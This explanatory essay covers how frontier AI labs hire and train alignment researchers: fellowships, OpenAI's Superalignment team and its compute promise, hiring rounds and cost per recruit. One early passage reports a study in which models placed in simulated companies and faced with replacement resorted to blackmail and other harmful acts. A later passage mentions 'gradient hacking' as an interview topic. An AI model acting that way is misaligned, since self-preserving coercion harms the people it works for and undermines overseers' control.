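# How frontier AI labs recruit and train alignment researchers

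## Why AI labs try to enlarge the supply of safety researchers

A frontier lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. These labs compete to build more capable models, and they also employ researchers to make them safe. Safety researchers have been scarce for most of the field's short history, so the labs also pay to train new ones, both in their own programmes and in those of other organisations.

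### What counts as safety research

Capabilities research aims mainly to make AI systems able to do more. One example is developing a better algorithm for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and gets a reward for success. With the better algorithm, the same amount of computing power produces a model that solves more programming problems.

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also includes avoiding harmful side effects and staying under human control in its description of alignment. In one alignment project, trainees at Anthropic put 16 models into simulated companies where the models could read sensitive information and send email on their own. When faced with replacement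 or a conflict over goals, models from several developers did harmful things, including blackmail.

Safety research is broader than alignment research. It also covers robustness, misuse prevention, tests for dangerous capabilities, and oversight. Constantin reported in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (2026) that in July 2026 Anthropic was advertising for analysts to stop its models from helping anyone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This is safety work but not alignment work in the usual sense, because the danger is a model that faithfully does what such a user intends. Safety research can also include ethics and privacy, which OpenAI (2026) listed among the priority areas for its Safety Fellowship, along with the oversight of AI agents.

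Researchers disagree about where safety ends and capabilities begin, so any count of safety researchers depends on where the line is drawn. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. RLHF is dual-use because it makes models both better behaved and easier to sell. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) classifies it as "alignment capabilities" research, meaning work on new ways to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and separates this from "alignment science", which studies whether those methods work. Some people in the field doubted that RLHF was really safety research. Anthropic replied that later safety techniques had built on it, that it makes models more useful as assistants in alignment research, and that developers will invest more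 in safety if it makes their products more valuable. However, revenue from more valuable products also pays for more capabilities research.

Estimates of how much AI research concerns safety depend on how safety is defined. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI, or about one in eight. For *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a language model classified every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026 and labelled 4.2% as safety. Some difference is expected because the samples differ, but "safety and reliability" is also a broader category than "safety".

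Training programmes raise the same difficulty. A September 2026 careers notice, USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), lists an AI safety track alongside tracks in reinforcement learning and the performance of machine-learning systems. In 2023, Anthropic itself classified work on better reinforcement learning algorithms and more efficient models as capabilities research. Counting everyone in such a programme therefore doesn't give the number of new safety researchers.

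### Why train people as well as hire them

In the 2010s, a few small groups at OpenAI, DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) and a handful of universities and nonprofits did most of this work. The model behind *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that there were about 50 full-time researchers in 2015. A reader who remembered the period guessed 30 at most, and the analyst agreed that 50 was too high. Even in early 2023, OpenAI's team working on aligning systems more capable than people had about seven members, according to the essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*. Larger dedicated teams formed in the 2020s. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, gave safety research as a main reason for its existence. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023. Anthropic now has separate teams for alignment, interpretability (how models work internally) and stress-testing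 models to learn what they can do.

Labs that wanted to staff such teams had few people to recruit. According to the same field analysis, technical safety work employed about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in 2025, where two half-time workers count as one FTE. Universities normally train researchers, but they had produced few in this field. At the three machine-learning conferences, safety papers made up 0.3% of those accepted in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026. Somebody who began a doctorate in 2019 had little to read on the subject and probably few supervisors to choose from. Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford are among the biggest producers of safety articles in *The state of global AI safety research*, a survey of publications by ETO, an observatory at Georgetown University. But most of the university groups in the field analysis have fifteen people or fewer.

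The skills are also hard to pick up alone. John Teichman of MATS Research, a nonprofit that trains safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. He concluded that perhaps the most important skill, and the hardest to cultivate, is research taste, which is the ability to pick a promising question, cut it down to a workable size and decide what to do next without constant guidance. A fellowship gives people some months to develop it beside someone who already has it. Teichman also found that people can study some of the work only inside a lab. To put a safety technique into a commercial model, for example, engineers have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions.

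Anthropic made a related argument about research in general in 2023. It said that researchers need access to frontier models because some safety methods work only on large models, and some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level. This is a good reason for labs to train some researchers themselves, but a weaker reason for them to do most of the training. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, from February 2026, acknowledges that labs have no comparative advantage in many useful kinds of research, and includes conceptual and theoretical work among those outsiders can pursue.

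Anthropic and OpenAI have both given the shortage of safety researchers as a reason for their programmes. When Anthropic announced its Fellows Program in December 2024, it wrote that the challenges ahead called for "a broader pool of researchers". It added that many talented engineers and scientists wanted to do safety research but did not know how to switch. In the previous year it had worked with outside collaborators on about a dozen projects, many of which had appeared at leading conferences. OpenAI wrote in its April 2026 announcement that one aim of its fellowship was to "develop the next generation of talent".

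Older work on the economics of science supports the idea that money for hiring is not enough. In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, Romer (2000) argued that American policy had subsidised companies' demand for scientists and engineers without asking whether universities would train more of them. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) found that a significant part of any increase in government research funding ends up as higher wages, because most research spending is salaries and the number of researchers responds only weakly to pay. He estimated that the usual calculations therefore overstate the effect of research policy by as much as 30 to 50%.

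AI labs train safety researchers to try to increase the number of qualified people they can hire. If the labs together doubled their spending on safety salaries and the number of qualified people rose by only 10%, average pay would rise by about 82%, and nine-tenths of the new money would go to higher pay rather than additional researchers.

It is uncertain how far Goolsbee's result applies here, because people can enter machine learning from neighbouring subjects faster than a country can educate a new generation of aeronautical engineers. Anthropic (2026) relies on this in its residency for professors, founders and senior engineers, which requires no background in machine learning because many of the field's senior researchers began as physicists, mathematicians or neuroscientists. Experienced professionals do seem to be responding. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews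 with 18 of them who were making serious efforts to move into the field. The supply of people who can already supervise others probably responds more slowly.

### What the lab gets in return

According to economist Gary Becker's standard theory of training, a company should not pay to teach skills that are useful everywhere. The worker can take them to a rival, so the company must either pay the full market value of the new skills or lose the worker. Either way, it doesn't recover the cost of the training. Alignment research is a general skill of this kind, and a fellow usually isn't even an employee.

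Acemoglu and Pischke (1996), in *Why Do Firms Train?*, explain why companies do it anyway. In their model a worker produces

y = a(t) × q

where t is the amount of training, a(t) the general skill that results and q the worker's own ability. At the start nobody knows q. After the first period the employer knows it and rival companies do not. If the rivals knew it, they would offer each worker the full a(t)q, and the employer would gain nothing from having trained anyone. As they don't, they offer a wage that reflects the average person who leaves, and that group includes people the employer let go for low ability. The employer can therefore keep its better workers for less than they produce. Because skill multiplies ability, training raises what the company keeps, so it pays for some training, though less than would be best for everyone.

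They tested this on German apprentices. Those who left their firm for military service left for a reason unrelated to ability, so they avoided the low wages that rival firms offer ordinary leavers. These military leavers later earned about as much as, or more than, the apprentices who stayed, although measures of ability suggested they were somewhat less able.

For an AI lab, the equivalent advantage is seeing candidates early. Teichman's interviewees put more weight on having worked with someone, or on the word of a colleague they trusted, than on credentials, interviews or even publications. A lab whose staff have supervised a fellow for months knows the quality of that fellow's work before other employers do. But other employers can soon learn about it too, because mentors can give references and more than 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published work from their fellowship. Acemoglu and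 Pischke's model would predict less training when other employers can learn this so soon, so seeing candidates early probably explains only part of what the labs spend.

Labs also have the simpler motive of filling their own vacancies. Over 35% of fellows from Anthropic's past cohorts later joined the company full-time to work on safety. The company also reports helping many others find safety jobs elsewhere, which suggests that recruitment is not the fellowship's only purpose.

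Training also gives a lab some influence over what the field studies. Anthropic's mentors pitch project ideas to fellows, who choose among them and shape them further, and the projects follow the company's overall research priorities. A newcomer's first paper, and perhaps the next few, will tend to address the lab's questions. Apprenticeship works this way in most sciences, and the lab's questions may well be good ones, but training more researchers does not necessarily make the field more varied. Grants can avoid this problem. OpenAI's February 2026 grant, for example, went to a fund with its own selection process, which OpenAI says it does not influence.

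The evidence for reputation as a motive is weaker. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) notes that the fellowship began while AI companies were facing more scrutiny over how they manage risk. A company under such scrutiny can usefully point to a safety programme. But the timing is equally consistent with sincere concern about risk, and a company can have both motives.

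### Entries, transfers and exits

It helps to treat the safety workforce as a stock, like the water in a tank. The workforce is everyone whose main job is safety research, whether at a lab, a university, a nonprofit or a government institute. People enter when an employer hires them from another field or when they find a safety job after training. They leave when they move to capabilities research or out of the field. So:

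workforce next year = workforce this year + entrants − leavers

The equation omits transfers between employers because they do not change the size of the workforce. Carlsmith (2025) describes one in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. After almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a funder, where he wrote about how AI systems might seek power, he moved to Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude. He may do more good in the new job, but his move did not add to the total number of safety researchers.

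A lab's safety team can grow much faster than the total safety workforce. In a hypothetical case, a lab's team grows from 40 people to 60. Twelve of the recruits already did safety research at nonprofits and universities, and eight are new to the field. In the same year, six safety researchers elsewhere switch to capabilities research. The lab reports growth of 20, but the workforce has grown by only two. Even two may overstate the lab's net addition, which is only the increase that would not have happened otherwise, because some of the eight might have entered safety research without the lab. The workforce figure can also understate the lab's effect. If a nonprofit replaces a researcher it lost to the lab with a newcomer, the lab's hire has indirectly brought someone into the field.

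Finishing a training programme also doesn't guarantee a job in the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) puts the number of people expected to finish research fellowships in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500, several times the field's roughly 600 FTEs the year before. The 600 may be an undercount, and its author conceded as much for the big labs. Still, the field would have to grow extraordinarily fast to employ most of those fellows, and Teichman's interviews suggest that it can't. Each senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before the quality of supervision drops, so organisations pick the few who need little supervision. More training places will not fix that quickly, because it takes years for a fellow to become a supervisor.

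The labs influence these flows in four ways. They hire people directly onto alignment or other safety teams. They run in-house fellowships, which are paid, fixed-term research placements under the lab's own mentors. Fellows are usually not employees. The labs also fund research that they do not run, as OpenAI did with its $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a fund that UK AISI created. Finally, their staff mentor trainees in independent programmes, such as the one described in MATS Research's *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* (2026), which includes mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

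All four cost money, and the companies that pay for them are spending far more on making their models more capable. For the safety workforce to keep pace with investment in AI, it would have to double whenever that investment doubles. If it grew by only 50%, there would be more safety researchers than before but fewer for each dollar invested. The labs' hiring figures cannot show whether the workforce is keeping pace, because every lab could report a larger safety team in a year when the total number of safety researchers stayed the same.

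## Hiring directly into alignment teams

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both advertised alignment research jobs and explained publicly whom they wanted and why. OpenAI did so in July 2023, when it launched its Superalignment team, which it dissolved ten months later. Google DeepMind advertised in 2022 and 2025 for a group whose history goes back to 2016.

### The jobs and the people labs want

The usual jobs are research scientist and research engineer. A scientist decides which experiments to run, and an engineer builds the software that runs them. Larger teams also need research managers, who break a vague question into pieces that people can work on. These roles overlap. In 2023, Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, told Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, that everyone on the team had to write code and run experiments.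 He said most people did more engineering when the next step was clear and more research when it wasn't.

A team's research topic also affects whom it needs to hire. In 2022 one of Google DeepMind's alignment teams was working on debate, a method in which two AI systems give evidence and counterarguments to a human judge. Whether debate works depends partly on how people judge arguments, so the team advertised for cognitive scientists who could design experiments with human participants. It did not ask for machine learning experience.

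Neither lab required a doctorate. In 2022 Google DeepMind said it would consider research scientists without one, but did not expect to see such candidates in practice. In 2025 it repeated that it would consider them, without the caveat. As a rough test for engineers, it said in 2022 that someone who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours was probably worth interviewing. Leike suggested that people from other technical subjects could spend six months reimplementing papers and then apply. He advised against starting a PhD at that point, because he thought there might not be time to finish it before the work mattered.

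Candidates needed to know even less about alignment. OpenAI's process consisted of a technical screening, a conversation with a team member, two to four interviews on coding or machine learning, and one on cultural fit. Google DeepMind warned applicants that they might be asked, for example, whether an AI assistant that learned about its own training would "gradient hack", or behave in ways that steer how training changes it. Candidates could ask what the term meant, and the interviewers had no correct answer in mind. The interviewers wanted to see how candidates thought about a confusing question. This ability is close to the research taste that hiring managers told MATS Research was so hard to find.

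In its 2025 round, Google DeepMind planned to hire mostly engineers first and expected a more even split later in the year. The team thought that much of the work was fairly obvious and mainly required good execution, which helps to explain the early focus on engineers. It called such projects "roofshots", as opposed to moonshots. It also preferred projects that Google could build into its own models, or that needed more computing power than outsiders have. Experiments that large are hard to run. Leike told Wiblin that even fine-tuning GPT-4 (training the finished model a little further) involved a large distributed system that was difficult to debug. He said good ideas would not be enough, because somebody had to build and test them.

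Supply is probably another reason. An engineer from a technology company can be useful on an existing project within weeks, but a scientist who hasn't yet learned to choose good questions in alignment needs much more help.

### Persuading people to change subject

Most of the people Leike wanted to hire had never worked on alignment, because so few people had. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team's launch announcement, told successful machine-learning researchers "this is your time to make the switch". It argued that aligning very capable systems is fundamentally a machine-learning problem, so these researchers already had the main skill. They could learn the rest on the job. Leike thought that inexperience might help, because newcomers would see the problems differently.

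OpenAI could also offer things most employers could not. Recruits would work on some of the most capable models in existence, with a great deal of compute, alongside one of the company's founders. Their ambitious goal would be to solve the core technical problems within four years. This was a good offer for a researcher who liked hard problems and had no strong opinion about AI risk.

People who already worried about AI risk objected instead that working at a lab might speed up the technology they feared. Leike told them not to apply to the capabilities team. But he would not promise that alignment work had no effect on capabilities, and he expected some of the biggest alignment advances to affect them.

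Google DeepMind's team responded to similar doubts at more length in 2025. It argued that safety methods need to be in use at Google because Google is one of the companies most likely to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person across most intellectual tasks. It added that Google's safety policies can influence governments and other developers. Some people suspected that labs paid for safety research to avoid regulation or attract idealistic staff. The team answered that DeepMind's founders were interested in AGI safety in 2010, when showing that interest was bad for one's career. This is decent evidence about the founders' motives but weaker evidence about Google's, because Google bought the company later and controls the budget. The team conceded that some people with influence at Google don't take AGI safety seriously, and that more urgent business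 can take priority over it.

It also told applicants that a lack of compute was not holding back any of its projects. Applicants had good reason to ask about this, because Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, said after resigning in May 2024 that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

### The Superalignment team

OpenAI announced the team on 5 July 2023. The company expected RLHF to fail once models were much smarter than the people judging their answers. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research itself, so it intended to use a lot of compute and relatively few people. In episode 24 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (Filan, 2023), Leike said the team had about 20 people. He thought it might reach 30 by the end of the year and probably would not pass 100 within the four years.

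The corresponding group had about seven members early that year, but not all of the growth came from outside the company. OpenAI formed the new team from its previous alignment team and researchers from elsewhere at OpenAI. Those who had been doing other kinds of research were still new to the safety workforce.

The team was also only a small part of what OpenAI might have called alignment. Leike told Filan that the old alignment team had two halves. One worked on the company's current models, and after ChatGPT's success that work spread across many product teams and came to involve more than a hundred people, perhaps several hundred. The other studied problems that did not exist yet, and it became Superalignment. OpenAI had 20 alignment researchers in 2023 if one counts only Superalignment, or well over 100 if one includes the people working on current models.

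#### The promise of 20%

OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Leike told Filan that the secured compute included everything the company could already use or had ordered. He believed the commitment was the largest single investment in alignment so far, and that it might exceed all the others combined. The figure had to be large enough to look serious while leaving OpenAI enough compute to keep training frontier models.

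OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, not of what it bought later. Suppose it had secured 100,000 chips and so promised 20,000. If its total doubled every year, it would have 800,000 chips three years later, and the promised 20,000 would be 2.5% of them. One of Wiblin's listeners raised this problem within weeks of the announcement. Leike replied that the promise should be compared with earlier spending on alignment, and that it was much more than a threefold increase.

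In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team was short of compute. Half a dozen people familiar with its work said it had never received anything close to the promised amount. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between budget meetings, but the company's leaders routinely turned down Superalignment's requests.

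*OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, quotes an April 2026 New Yorker article in which four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it received between 1 and 2% of the company's compute. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, who reportedly told him the commitment had never been realistic. Researchers on the team believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes.

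Most of these sources are anonymous, and some of the same people may have spoken to both publications. They had a reason to hide their names. At the time of Kahn's report, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed the company to take back the shares of former employees who criticised it. (Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never done this and was changing the agreements.)

It is harder to decide whether OpenAI broke its promise, because nobody had defined it. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. On that last reading, 1 to 2% in the first year would have been on schedule. OpenAI had also written that it expected many teams to contribute, and Leike himself had told Wiblin that the compute was for the problem and "not necessarily for this particular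 team". None of this explains why the company kept refusing requests from the team it had called its main research bet, or why Murati would call the commitment unrealistic. OpenAI also dissolved the team in the first year, so the team could never have received a larger allocation in a later year.

#### The end of the team

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent fired Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted to fire him. Most of the staff rebelled, Altman came back, and Sutskever lost his board seat and never returned to work. Kahn's sources said Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. One source said the team had been short of compute from the start, and five others thought the shortage got worse after he stopped coming in.

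Sutskever's departure became official in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". On 17 May Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its wider research. The company told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was reassigning them. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports OpenAI's account that it was integrating the work more deeply with its research teams and had begun to do so weeks earlier.

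There is a reasonable case for that decision. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, granted that critics had grounds for scepticism but was open to spreading safety researchers through the research organisation instead of keeping them apart. OpenAI's history offers some support, since work on aligning current models had already moved out of its specialist team, and far more people worked on it afterwards. Researchers who sit with the people training a model can also find out sooner whether their methods work.

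Alignment of current models spread because it made ChatGPT a better product, but research on systems that don't exist yet has no product to improve. After Leike's resignation, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that they wanted tight feedback loops and rigorous testing. Kahn understood this as a move towards testing models in development and away from theoretical work on the safety of later ones. If so, the reorganisation changed what the researchers worked on as well as who managed them.

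John Schulman, another co-founder, was to take over Leike's role, according to The Decoder, but he too had left by August. Fortune (2024) named him among eight departures, along with Collin Burns, who had led Superalignment's work on how models generalise from easy problems to hard ones. OpenAI had assembled the group Leike led and funded its early research. By the end of May, Leike had joined Anthropic, a competitor, to "continue the superalignment mission" with a new team working on several of the same topics.

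The promise of compute was useful to OpenAI while people believed it. Leike later told the New Yorker that the effort had been "a pretty effective retention tool". After the promise failed, rivals may have benefited instead. Fortune (2024) suggested in its Eye on AI newsletter that May that declining trust in Altman could be helping companies such as Anthropic attract researchers.

That summer, five senators wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it would honour its commitment to spend 20% of its computing resources on AI safety research (U.S. Senate, 2024). OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold its promise of 20% for "safety-related research over multiple years" (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). This was a looser promise than the original. In 2023 OpenAI had described Superalignment as an addition to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. "Safety-related research" could include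 that existing work, so the company might reach 20% without doing anything new.

### OpenAI's recruitment since then

OpenAI still advertises for alignment researchers. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), which tracks the company's job board, showed on 21 August 2026 that a "Researcher, Alignment" vacancy had been open for two years and a "Researcher, Robustness & Safety Training" vacancy for more than three. FirstIn suggests that long-running vacancies usually mean a high bar, poor pay or candidates who turn the job down. But a company that always wants more alignment researchers could also leave one advertisement up and hire from it repeatedly. The other eight of the ten oldest vacancies were engineering jobs, mostly in data and infrastructure, so there is little sign here that safety jobs are especially hard to fill.

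The company has also started to examine motivation more formally. *OpenAI is piloting a 'mission interview' for candidates* (Forlini, October 2026) describes a trial interview about how applicants think and how they would contribute to OpenAI's stated goal that AGI should benefit all of humanity. OpenAI had set up a small team in 2024 to promote that goal and later disbanded it (Platformer, *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*). Leike was already applying a narrower version of this test in 2023, when he told Wiblin that the bigger filter, besides skill in coding and machine learning, was whether people really cared about the problem.

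OpenAI's current view of the kind of work Superalignment did is less clear. When the New Yorker asked to interview its researchers on existential safety (preventing human extinction or something comparable), a representative answered "That's not, like, a thing", according to Tech Brew. One representative's answer is weak evidence, and the alignment vacancy was open at the time. Still, three years earlier OpenAI had mentioned human extinction in the announcement it used to recruit for Superalignment.

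### Google DeepMind's slower growth

In mid-2024 Google DeepMind's AGI safety group reported that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. Together these make

1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.90

so the group had nearly doubled in about a year and a half. When a reader asked how many people that was, a member of the group replied that any figure between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundary. The range left out people working on the safety of present-day products and on adversarial robustness, which is a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it misbehave. The growth rates came from one admittedly arbitrary boundary, though the group expected other boundaries to give similar rates.

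The group, at one of the largest AI companies in the world, grew by 90% between the start of 2023 and mid-2024. If it had 30 to 50 members by the end of that period, it started with roughly 16 to 26 and gained 14 to 24. That gain equals 2 to 4% of the 600 or so full-time equivalents who did technical safety work in 2025. The field may have grown by less, because some of the recruits may have come from other safety jobs.

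In 2022 the group was recruiting for two teams. One ran many small projects, and the other ran a few large ones to try to make the most promising methods work on the strongest models. By 2025 the group had grown, and the two teams had become a single AGI Safety and Alignment Team. It worked on alignment, including interpretability and ways of using AI to help people supervise AI, and on the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy on what to do as its models approach dangerous capabilities.

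Public hiring rounds were infrequent. The 2025 round was open until at least 28 February, and the team said it probably would not hold another that year, although it would keep the applications and hire from them later. It had given a similar warning in its 2022 notice. Someone who finished a training programme in summer 2025 would probably have had to wait until 2026 or get in through a personal contact.

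### Managers, compute and a mandate

The two labs' teams were similar in size and recruited people with similar skills. They differed most in what recruits found when they arrived.

Google DeepMind's team said in 2025 that it was much shorter of people than of compute. It estimated that increasing staff by any percentage up to 25% would help about ten times as much as increasing compute by the same percentage, though this is a guess from a recruitment notice. Leike had sounded just as confident about compute when he was recruiting in July 2023, telling Filan that his team could probably get more if it had a good way to spend it. Less than a year later he resigned, complaining of a compute shortage.

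When compute is the constraint, new recruits add much less. Suppose a team of 20 researchers has enough compute for ten large experiments a quarter, so each researcher can lead one every six months. If the team hires ten more people and gets no more compute, each can lead one every nine months. The new people can still write papers, work on small models and help with each other's experiments, but the team does no more large-scale research, which was supposed to be the reason for working at a lab.

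Google DeepMind also warned that if a team grew by more than 25% in a short time, the next recruit could make it less effective. This is probably because existing members have to supervise newcomers while doing their own research. If ten people new to alignment joined a team of 20, there would be only two existing members to teach each of them. Experienced managers could help, but they are hard to find. Leike told Wiblin that research skill and management skill may be negatively correlated, and that he hoped to find people who had already led a research group in another area of machine learning.

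A team also needs a mandate, which means a job that the rest of the company accepts and a senior person who will defend it. Superalignment had a clear goal, but it depended heavily on Sutskever to secure company resources, and it lost him over a dispute unrelated to its research budget. Google DeepMind's team had four leaders in 2025 and the backing of Shane Legg, one of the company's founders. Other departments also had to take part regularly in its work on the Frontier Safety Framework, which applies across Google and needed the agreement of many people outside the team. This probably makes the team harder to dissolve, but that is untested because Google DeepMind has not had a leadership crisis like OpenAI's.

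## Anthropic's fellowships and residency

Anthropic trains many of its alignment researchers before it hires them. Its Fellows Program pays people to spend several months on a safety project under the company's mentors. In a 2025 advertisement for someone to run it, Anthropic wrote that this and similar programmes had recently led to most of its research papers and most of the new hires on its Alignment Science team. Anthropic can watch a fellow do research for four months, whereas OpenAI and Google DeepMind had to judge applicants in their public hiring rounds from a few interviews.

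### From application to paper

Anthropic described its selection process in most detail for its October 2025 cohort. Applicants supplied references and took a 90-minute Python test, reworking fairly ordinary code as the requirements changed. The next stage was a 55-minute coding interview with no machine learning. Finalists did a five-hour research project at home, discussed it for half an hour, and spent 15 minutes talking through research ideas with a lead from the Alignment Science team. Anthropic called their references during this stage.

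This process tests programming more thoroughly than research taste, the skill that hiring managers told MATS Research was hardest to cultivate. The home project probably reveals some research taste, but candidates spend only 15 minutes discussing what is worth studying. The emphasis on programming fits Anthropic's stated preference for people who can carry out research over people with credentials. Fellows don't need a doctorate, publications or experience in machine learning, and Anthropic says that some successful fellows came from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. But they need the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, because the company doesn't sponsor visas for them.

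Fellows usually work on projects proposed by Anthropic's researchers. The programme lead collects the written proposals, asks for comments and helps select the best. At the start of the fellowship, mentors pitch the selected ideas over several discussion sessions. Fellows say which they prefer, the company matches them with mentors, and each pair works out the details of the project together.

Fellows then work on their research full-time for four months. In the pilot, mentors held weekly research meetings and answered questions on Slack in between. Anthropic wanted every pilot fellow to finish with a paper as first or joint first author. It now asks only for a public output, such as a paper.

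Fellows receive a weekly stipend, benefits, about $15,000 a month for computing and other research costs, and a desk in a shared workspace in Berkeley or London. They are not Anthropic employees. Constellation, an outside organisation, managed applications and interviews in 2026 and runs the Berkeley workspace.

The fellows mostly use publicly available tools. For the pilot, Anthropic said that all projects would use open-source models and public APIs, which are paid services that let outside programmers send requests to a company's models. By 2026 it said fellows would "primarily" use such tools. This is a little surprising, because some safety work needs access to a lab's unreleased models and internal systems, which is one of the best reasons for a lab to train researchers itself. Most fellows evidently do useful work without that access. Anthropic gives them money and supervision, which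 a university or nonprofit with enough good supervisors could also offer.

Good supervisors are scarce, though, and some of Anthropic's came from OpenAI, its main rival. Jan Leike and John Schulman were among 14 potential mentors for the pilot, and Collin Burns was on the list by 2026. All three had left OpenAI in 2024. They could now pass on experience that OpenAI had paid for to Anthropic's newcomers. Losses like this make companies reluctant to pay for general training.

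### Growth and results

The pilot began in March 2025 and offered 10 to 15 six-month places, with a stipend of $2,100 a week and about $10,000 a month per fellow for research. The October 2025 cohort was to have about 32 places, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Fellows Program 2025* (2025). Its fellowships lasted two months, and in mid-December the company decided which ones to extend by four months. By 2026 every fellowship lasted four months, and Anthropic was running several cohorts a year and paying fellows $3,850 a week, 83% more than in the pilot.

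More than 200 people had taken part by autumn 2026. If Anthropic filled the first two cohorts as planned, together they had at most 47 fellows, so more than 150 joined later.

The fellowship programme's published success rates fell as it grew. Anthropic reported that over 80% of the first cohort produced papers and over 40% joined the company to work on safety. It most recently reported that over 65% of all fellows had published work from their fellowship and over 35% of those in past cohorts had joined.

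Timing may explain part of the fall. Anthropic gave the later figures on a page inviting applications by 18 October 2026, when the cohort that began on 20 July had about a month left. If the 65% counts those fellows, it includes people who had not had time to publish. "Produced papers" may also be an easier standard than "published work".

But some later cohorts probably did worse. In an earlier 2026 job listing, Anthropic said that over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer. By April, Anthropic (2026) gave a range of 25 to 50% and attributed the 80% figure for papers to "one of our earlier cohorts". The 40% who received offers and the 35% who joined also can't be used to show a trend, because they measure different things.

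A lower rate can still mean many more recruits. If the pilot had 15 fellows and 40% joined, Anthropic gained six people. If 35% of 200 fellows joined, it gained 70. The 64 additional recruits would have come from 185 later fellows, a rate of just under 35%, so the rate would have fallen by only about five percentage points while the programme grew more than tenfold.

Seventy is probably too high, because the 35% applies to past cohorts and some of the 200 had not finished. If 50 of them were still working on their projects, the number of recruits would be about 53. Even that is slightly more than the upper estimate for Google DeepMind's whole AGI safety group in mid-2024.

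All these numbers come from Anthropic, mostly from pages meant to attract applicants. That alone is no reason to doubt them, but Anthropic has published no comparison group, so they can't show how much the fellowship changed anyone's career. Someone who passes two coding tests, a research project and several reference checks could probably get a good technical job without a fellowship. Some fellows might have published safety research anyway, and some might have joined Anthropic through the ordinary hiring process. The October 2025 cohort was selected again at the extension decision, when only fellows who were doing well got the full six months.

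Anthropic could test whether fellows would have entered safety work anyway fairly easily, using information it already has. It could compare applicants who narrowly missed a place with fellows who narrowly got one, since the two groups should be similar in ability. Suppose 50% of the fellows and 30% of the near misses worked in safety a year later. The fellowship would account for about 20 percentage points and selection for the other 30. The answer also matters for the size of the whole field, which depends on more than one company's recruitment.

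Publication rates have another weakness as a measure of training. An experienced researcher proposes the fellow's question and meets with the fellow regularly. The resulting paper shows that the two can do good work together, but it is weaker evidence that the fellow could now choose a good question alone.

### What each recruit costs

The latest dated report of the stipend is from June 2026, when Rumage (2026), in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, put the total for four months at a little over $65,000. The programme page for the January 2027 cohort refers applicants to the job description for the current rate, so that cohort may get a different amount. Four months of research funding at $15,000 adds $60,000, which makes about $125,000 per fellow. At a conversion rate of 35%, where the conversion rate is the share of fellows whom Anthropic later employs, the cost of each recruit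 is

($65,000 + $60,000) ÷ 0.35 ≈ $357,000

or roughly $360,000. The answer changes a lot with the conversion rate. It would be $500,000 at 25% and $250,000 at 50%.

For comparison, Anthropic offered between $210,000 and $435,000 a year for someone to run the programme. Finding and training one recruit therefore costs about as much as employing that manager for a year. Recruits who stay for several years will be paid far more than the company spent on training them.

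The calculation leaves out benefits, workspaces, Constellation's fees and the cost of assessing rejected applicants. The largest omission is probably mentors' time. Suppose a mentor costs the company $600,000 a year and spends one day a week on a single fellow. Over four months, that adds $40,000 and raises the cost per recruit to about $470,000. The real loss could be larger, because a senior alignment researcher who spends a fifth of the week on supervision has less time for research that few other people can do.

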